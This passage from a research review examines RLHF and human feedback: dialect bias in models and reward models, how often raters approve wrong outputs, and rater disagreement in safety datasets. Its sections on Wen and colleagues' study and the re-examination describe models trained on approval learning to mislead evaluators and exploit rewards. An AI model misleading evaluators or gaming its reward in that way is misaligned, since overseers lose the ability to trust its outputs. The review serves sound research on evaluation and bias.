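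On separate tests of stereotyping, Sparrow did worse after reinforcement learning. One test, BBQ, consists of questions about people in a short passage. Some questions are ambiguous because the passage does not settle the answer, so the right response is "I don't know". Scores run from −1 for a model that always goes against the stereotype to 1 for one that always follows it. The average score on the ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. The Winogender score rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

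These changes are small for a scale of that length. They occurred because the trained model had become less likely to say "I don't know", and when it guessed, it tended to guess the stereotype. Raters who prefer definite answers could produce this effect even if they don't favour stereotypes.

Glaese and colleagues note that their rules address only harms that a person can identify from a single example. If a chatbot rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists, no single answer breaks the rule against stereotypes.

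### Dialect prejudice

BBQ's questions name or describe the groups they are about. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice in responses to texts that never mention race. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used written texts in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans.

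They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the continuation. The two versions have the same content, so a consistent difference must come from the dialect. For each word x, they averaged this quantity over all the pairs:

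ln [ P(x after the African American English version) / P(x after the standard version) ]

If "lazy" is twice as likely after the dialect version, the pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. If the dialect makes no difference, the pair contributes 0. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real speakers also differ in what they talk about, and got similar results.

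Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 and two other older models linked African American English most strongly to adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three were also among the five adjectives that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951.

Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match speakers to occupations. The jobs the models associated least with African American English included psychologist, professor and economist, and those they associated most with it included cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although this relationship explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

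For the criminal cases, the models judged imaginary defendants, and the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, such as a tweet about a bad dream. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. No court works like this, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. But a tweet about a bad dream has no bearing on guilt, so it cannot justify treating the two groups differently.

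Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on text containing random noise, and concluded that a general tendency to mark down non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

One study compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. It scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt asked openly about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the only cue was dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance.

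Hofmann and colleagues write that feedback training widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice. They are right, but the gap widened because overt answers improved, and covert prejudice did not measurably worsen. The comparison covers only one pair of commercial models and nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

### Why raters miss it

As with the job references described earlier, each output can look reasonable by itself. A rater who sees the model's answer to a text in only one dialect cannot tell whether the answer would differ in the other.

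The conviction rates above differ by 6.6 percentage points. Even someone who saw verdicts in both dialects would need about 800 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Pairwise comparison does not solve this, because both answers respond to the same prompt and so to the same dialect. The reward model learns from those comparisons, none of which compares an answer to an African American English prompt with an answer to the same prompt in standard English.

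Developers could in principle add such pairs, but Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. They suggest this is because people generally know about overt racism and look for it, but are less aware of covert racism.

### Reward models and African American English

Feedback might add to dialect prejudice if the reward model handles one dialect worse than another. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher.

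All 17 did worse on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for the PIN of their partner's iPhone. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal in standard English but preferred an answer that gave a PIN in the translated version.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that 17 reward models gave to the same text in standard English and African American English. On the machine-translated text, all 17 scored standard English clearly higher. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference.

 

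The translations may be part of the problem. African American English speakers rated the naturalness of one tool's translations at only about 3 out of 5, and a reward model may give lower scores to text that sounds odd. Mire and colleagues also scored human-written texts, but they had to do so without any prompt, which is not how reward models normally work. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the preference for standard English, although it also rests on translated text.

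Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favoured replies in standard English even when the prompt was in African American English. This is less clearly a fault, because some speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect, and Mire and colleagues recommend asking them what they prefer.

### Tests of newer models

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. It tested Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after all of its later training, which includes human feedback but also other methods. Both versions had learned from the same original text. When asked directly whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, the earlier version gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the later one 8.1%. When asked instead to pair the words "black" and "white" with such items, the earlier version paired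 "black" with the negative item 64.1% of the time and the later one 91.4%. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

Much of the later version's 91.4% may reflect associations with the colour black rather than an increase in hidden racial bias, because the words "black" and "white" are ambiguous. The figure was almost the same, at 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, but fell to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced them. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the training taught the model to avoid prejudice when it recognises that the subject is race. It may not recognise this from a dialect.

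*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three tended to rate the standard English versions more favourably. The largest gaps were on articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which are partly judgements of the language itself. Most of the other gaps were small to moderate.

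The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%. Showing judges both dialects together to reduce bias may therefore help people, who may notice that the content is the same and correct for the difference, but it may make model judges more biased.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap between the ratings on about half the traits and widened it on others, so training aimed directly at the problem did not reliably fix it.

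*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on seven German dialects. Every model associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and labelling them as dialect speakers in the prompt often made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues found otherwise, but their overt test named a racial group rather than a way of speaking. Safety training may cover race much more thoroughly than dialect, which would explain the difference.

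Dialect does not always lead to worse treatment. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, requests on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was written in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Their answers to the dialect requests were slightly closer to a Wikipedia reference text but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The dialect prompts were artificial ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so real speakers might get different results.

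These researchers found that dialect bias persisted through several rounds of training improvements. None of them tested the leading models of late 2026, so their results don't show whether the newest systems still have this bias.

### Revising answers with user feedback

The strongest recent evidence for feedback concerns accuracy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a model corrects more errors when it has a user's comment. Without retraining the model, they asked it to improve a faulty answer, once with the comment and once without.

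For a controlled test, the researchers took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, one for each type of error. The model swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts might become a command to delete all accounts. For each of the 2,000 faulty answers, the same model then wrote a short comment like one a user might type, saying how to fix the error.

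They also collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer or corrected it. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answers.

| Answers revised | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Faults raised by real users | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
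| Faults raised by real users | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The large model left about two-thirds fewer planted errors unfixed, 4.4% compared with 13.7%, although the gain was only 9.3 percentage points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give slightly different figures for the small model elsewhere in the paper, 49.2% and 80.8%, but the gain is still more than 30 points.

Vaguer comments helped less. When a comment identified the problem but not the solution, the gain fell to about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one. When it said only that the answer was wrong, the gains were about 3 and 10 points. The comments on planted errors were always right because they came from the model that had planted them, whereas a real user often knows only that something seems wrong and is sometimes mistaken.

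The results from real conversations avoid that problem but are much harder to score. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. Its verdicts agreed well with human checks on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on real conversations (kappa 0.24, based on 63 cases). The scoring also measured whether the revision did what the user wanted, not whether the user was right, so a revision that followed a mistaken correction could count as a success.

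Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered the real complaints, using a model to remove feedback that was only a matter of taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the cases, so a developer who used every complaint as a correction would have much noisier data.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions of each answer without seeing the feedback. On real conversations, it preferred the revision made without feedback for both models. It also did so for the large model on planted errors, choosing that revision 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, with the rest ties. For the small model on planted errors, it preferred the revision made with feedback.

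Such a preference can be reasonable when both revisions fixed the error, so the researchers looked at just the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed it. On planted errors, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.8% for the small one. On real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%, although these depend on the unreliable scoring described above.

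Two other weaknesses of model judges seem to matter here. Revisions made without feedback more often changed an answer's style, and the judge seemed to prefer polished answers. Models were also worse at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. When judging the small model's revisions, Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if Gemini could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it needed feedback.

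Earlier researchers had compared revisions using a reward model and concluded that user feedback helped little. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring was at fault. If they are right, a developer who uses a model judge to decide whether human feedback is worth collecting will undervalue it most on the errors the model cannot find alone.

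## Tests with known answers and how often raters approve wrong outputs

An audit records only the faults that people notice. To count the faults they miss, researchers give raters outputs already known to be right or wrong and compare each verdict with the correct one, called the gold label. The label may come from an exam's answer key, a set of tests that a program must pass, or people who had much more time than the raters. Nearly all such experiments concern accuracy, because gold labels for fairness are scarce.

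### Two ways to count false approvals

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Papers usually call it the false positive rate. People easily confuse it with the share of *approved* outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and raters approve 80% of the right ones, or 640. If they also approve 40% of the wrong ones, that adds 80 wrong answers, and 80 of the 720 approved answers (11%) are wrong. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, 130 of the 770 approved answers (17%) are wrong. In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong, f the false approval rate and a the rate at which raters approve right answers, then

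share of approved answers that are wrong = wf / (wf + (1 − w)a)

In this illustration, overall approval rises from 72% in the first case to 77% in the second, although the model is no more accurate. A developer could mistake the rise for progress and miss the problem.

A highly accurate set of approved answers does not prove that the raters are good. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the formula shows that raters who approved 65% of wrong answers would still end up with a set that was 96% correct, mostly because 95% of the model's answers were correct before anyone rated them.

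### Confident wording

Raters miss more errors when the text sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. In a hidden instruction, they told the models to respond authoritatively, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude refusals.

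| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three styles in opposite orders. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have picked the assertive style as the most accurate, although it probably had the most errors. Even if every flag was justified, the crowdworkers caught fewer than one in ten of the assertive answers that contained a factual error.

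The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they describe their own labels as useful but not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

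Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned only £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look anything up, so many of them probably judged an answer by how it sounded.

The crowdworkers had agreed fairly well about factual errors in an earlier part of the study, but this did not mean they were catching them. Their chance-corrected agreement score was 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for whether the model had refused the request, which is easy to see.

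A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A refusal lowered the score most, and a factual error much less. In the experiment with different styles, assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could go in either direction, since a better answer may also sound more assertive. But if raters reward assertiveness for its own sake, training on their scores would make models sound surer without making them more accurate.

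### Errors in data that people had already checked

Annotators can miss errors even when their task is to check for them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined DeFacto, a dataset of summaries that human annotators had labelled for factual consistency. A model proposed errors that the annotators might have missed, and people reviewed each proposal. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent, 128 contained errors.

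That is 26% of the approved summaries, a higher share than in either illustrative case above. Calculating the false approval rate would also require the number of faulty summaries that the annotators caught. The count of 128 is uncertain because the reviewers sometimes could not decide whether a proposed error was real, and they may never have seen errors that both the annotators and the model missed.

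Raters also flag errors that are not there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as faulty. Only 45.3% of the annotations were judged correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task. Language models doing similar work did about as well, at 49.5%. Developers who use flagged errors for training therefore need to check the flags as well as the passages that nobody flagged.

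### Questions that are hard to check

How many errors people miss depends on how easily they can verify an answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families, the most advanced being the 2023 versions of GPT-4. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and carried out practical tasks such as adjusting a conference schedule. In one of two human studies, participants judged whether each output was correct, incorrect or an evasion, or said they were unsure.

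People rarely approved wrong answers only when the tasks were easy additions or a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can confirm that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq", but a person needs a map and a list of populations to confirm the name of the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain. People could tell that a question was hard, but they did not reject enough answers to hard questions to offset the models' higher error rate on them.

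Early models, which had only learned to predict text, often produced output that did not answer the question. Models trained further, with human feedback or examples of instructions, almost always answered, so they gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones for people to catch. Raters reject a reply that makes no sense, but they may approve a plausible wrong answer. Suppose a model used to give 20 wrong answers and 50 non-answers to 100 questions, and now gives 40 wrong answers and no non-answers. Raters who accept half of all wrong answers will approve 20 of them instead of 10, even though they are no worse at judging.

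Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts and left out models that use external tools or extended reasoning, as the leading models now do. Their main results on human raters compare levels of difficulty rather than models, so they show that people miss many errors on most tasks, but not that people miss a larger share of the errors in newer models.

### False approval before and after RLHF

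To find out whether training on human judgements makes errors harder to spot, researchers have to test raters on the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for reading questions and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2025, and it is now often cited for the claim that RLHF teaches models to fool people.

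In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). Panels of three to five people had already established the right answers, working without a time limit. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through a freelancing site. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each output, with the passage in front of them.

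In the programming task, a model wrote a short Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts. Before the main study, the researchers trained the evaluators and dropped those who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were therefore more motivated and better screened than many people who rate model outputs.

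Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

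| Task and reward | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose by much more than their approval rate. If correctness stayed roughly constant, they must also have approved fewer of the right answers. They had therefore become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

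Several checks support the measurements. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

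The researchers also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make errors so convincing only when wrong answers can earn a high reward.

### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the training Wen and colleagues presented as standard RLHF was far from standard. Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, and found this when they read its code and reran part of it.

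The code cut the reading passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage, so it could not check whether the argument was true.

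A model trained this way has almost no way to learn to give the right answer, because it can raise its reward only by making the argument sound better. In the reruns, the trained model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time correcting these faults. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing.

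Chandna and colleagues also put the old faults back, including the missing text, while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy again stayed close to guessing, so the missing text does explain why the original model failed to learn the task. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, the pattern that had suggested the model was exploiting the reward. Since this pattern disappeared even with the text missing, the older model or another detail of the setup must have contributed to it. The test therefore does not support the claim in their summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern.

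Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model. They argued that real raters with limited time cannot check a long text, and that judges in earlier experiments had not been shown the whole story either. They also said that common training software truncates long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may have the same problem. They stand by their description of the effect as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

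The point about time is fair, since an evaluator reading at an ordinary 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. But an evaluator could look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model could not, and according to Chandna and colleagues the judges in the earlier work had other information to rely on. The reply also does not explain why the published paper mentioned neither restriction, which left readers with no way of knowing that the model usually could not have answered correctly.

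Wen and colleagues found that people approved many more of the wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they found nothing to suggest a miscount. The experiment is good evidence that a model can become much harder to judge when its training rewards plausible arguments and gives it no way to find the correct answer, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF, with the full text available, has an effect this large.

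The programming result is more credible, although the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

Before RLHF, screened evaluators with a financial incentive approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers in the reading task and 30% of the wrong programs. These figures do not depend on the disputed training. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgements of paid raters.

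### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with a sound setup on a recent model. Newer experiments do measure how often people accept wrong answers from models released since then, but none covers the leading models of late 2026.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. The questions came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, which is roughly the position of a rater whose task is too hard.

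Five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answer. The approval rates below follow from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
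| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In every group, people approved about half of the wrong answers. The results are less clear than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. Showing the full reasoning raised approval of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and people who saw it had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, as people who saw arguments on both sides. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop from 53% to 47% could easily be chance.

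A model's suggestion can also sway people on the questions where a developer most needs their independent judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions because the model had low confidence in its answers, 76 of which were wrong. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the candidates made people much more accurate on the questions the model had got right, but did not significantly help them on the others.

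People may find it easier to confirm good work than to catch a mistake. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They generally judged the tasks with errors less accurately than those without. A rater who approves nearly everything will show this pattern, and will appear accurate in any test where most outputs are correct.

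Practice seems to help only if people find out whether they were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some students had an adviser with a record of arguing for right answers, and others had one with a record of arguing for wrong ones.

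When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that information, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference. The students could not tell from the arguments alone that an adviser had been wrong every time.

The model in these conversations had been instructed to defend an answer, so the percentages do not apply directly to raters reading ordinary outputs. Students had also averaged only 47% correct in an earlier check of the questions, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the model's. But raters on difficult tasks are often in the same position, and they may never learn whether an answer they approved was wrong. If someone knows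 the right answers, developers could mix in items with gold labels and tell raters how they did.

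## Rating surveys and how far people disagree

People often disagree about whether a reply is offensive, biased or unsafe, and there is no correct answer to check their judgements against. A few datasets include details about the people who gave each judgement, so researchers can check whether the disagreement follows age, gender, ethnicity or country. Some of it does, but people who share these traits also disagree a great deal with each other.

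### DICES

Google researchers built DICES to record how different people judge the safety of a chatbot (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In one set, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". In a second set, each of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

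The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analysed both sets together, reports that frequent disagreement with other raters was also a ground for suspicion. Each suspect's answers were inspected by hand before anyone was removed, but treating disagreement as suspicious still risks discarding sincere dissent from a dataset meant to record it.

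Agreement on the 350 conversations was low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24. To see how much of the disagreement ran between groups, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divided two kinds of agreement:

group association = agreement within a group / agreement between that group and all other raters

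A value of 1 means members of the group agree with outsiders as much as with each other. If agreement is 0.25 within the group and 0.20 with outsiders, the value is 1.25. In DICES, the values ranged from 1.05 for age to 1.26 for gender and ethnicity combined. The groups differ, but a panel drawn entirely from one of them would still disagree about most of the same things.

Homan and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. A statistical model accounted for 59% of the variation in verdicts using only the identity of the rater and the conversation, and 60% when race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection were added. Most of the remaining 40% must come from how particular people reacted to particular conversations, or from carelessness. The added factors alone accounted for about 28%, but that figure overstates the role of demographics because the last phase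 used different and more harmful conversations.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The statistical models had no separate term for country, and more than half the people who rated the larger set were in India, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they lived. Age had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself on whether older or younger raters were stricter.

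### How a majority label hides a minority

Homan and colleagues report how raters judged a DICES conversation in which a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great! I will be here when you return!"

| Raters | Number | Called the reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 61 (59%) |
| Black | 23 | 16 (70%) |
| White | 25 | 9 (36%) |

A developer who keeps only the majority label, "unsafe", loses the fact that 35 people called the reply safe and 8 were unsure.

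Here the majority sided with most of the Black raters, but this depended on who was in the pool, because DICES had recruited similar numbers from each ethnic group. Suppose a pool contains only Black and White raters, who vote at the rates in the table. If b is the Black share of the pool, then

share calling the reply unsafe = 0.70b + 0.36(1 − b)

Less than half the pool will call the reply unsafe when b, the Black share of raters, is below about 41%. If one rater in eight is Black, only 40% will call it unsafe, and the majority label will not reflect what most of the Black raters said. With a small panel, the label also depends on chance. Three people drawn at random from the actual 104 would fail to produce a majority for "unsafe" 37% of the time.

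Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reply because of the history of racist violence in the United States. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in knowledge, since a rater who misses the reference sees only a cheerful answer. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it does not show the usual size of the gap between Black and White raters.

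### PRISM and PRISM-X

Participants in PRISM wrote their own conversations, whereas those in DICES all rated the same ones. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each that roughly matched the British and American populations. Participants opened conversations on any subject, on their values or on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

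The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these regional shifts are probably noise, because the ranking also varied a lot by chance. In repeated random samples of 100 participants, any of the top ten models could rank well. The ranking also depended on the subject, and people in different regions asked about different things.

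Participants' backgrounds only loosely predicted the topics they raised. In one cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists, seven of the people asking were religious and seven were not. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that people who asked the same thing still had different preferences. Few participants rated the same replies, so PRISM cannot show exactly how much of the disagreement comes from differences between individuals.

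No model suited most people. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown beside three other models.

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants talked to both versions and the original model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Most of the gain came from feedback that people had in common, although a larger model with more data on each person might adapt better.

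Not all disagreement between people reflects stable differences in taste. Participants both scored and ranked the same four conversations, and they ranked their highest-scored conversation first only 69% of the time. Their general preferences were steadier, and when shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected what they wanted.

### Community Alignment

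Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, the ratings will not show that people disagree about this.

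The researchers, mostly at Meta, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four answers. Three had been edited to express different values, for example traditional, secular or balanced between the two. In every country, people's choices spread widely across the range, with the largest number near the middle, so a country's average would describe many of its people badly. The main results do not break down this spread by age, gender or ethnicity.

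The 21 language models varied much less than people did. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. Four answers sampled from a model included at least one with traditional values just 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the answers, and its accuracy was 80% to 91% on examples whose type was already known.

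Meta used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same answers, which PRISM rarely allows.

### Group traits and individual differences

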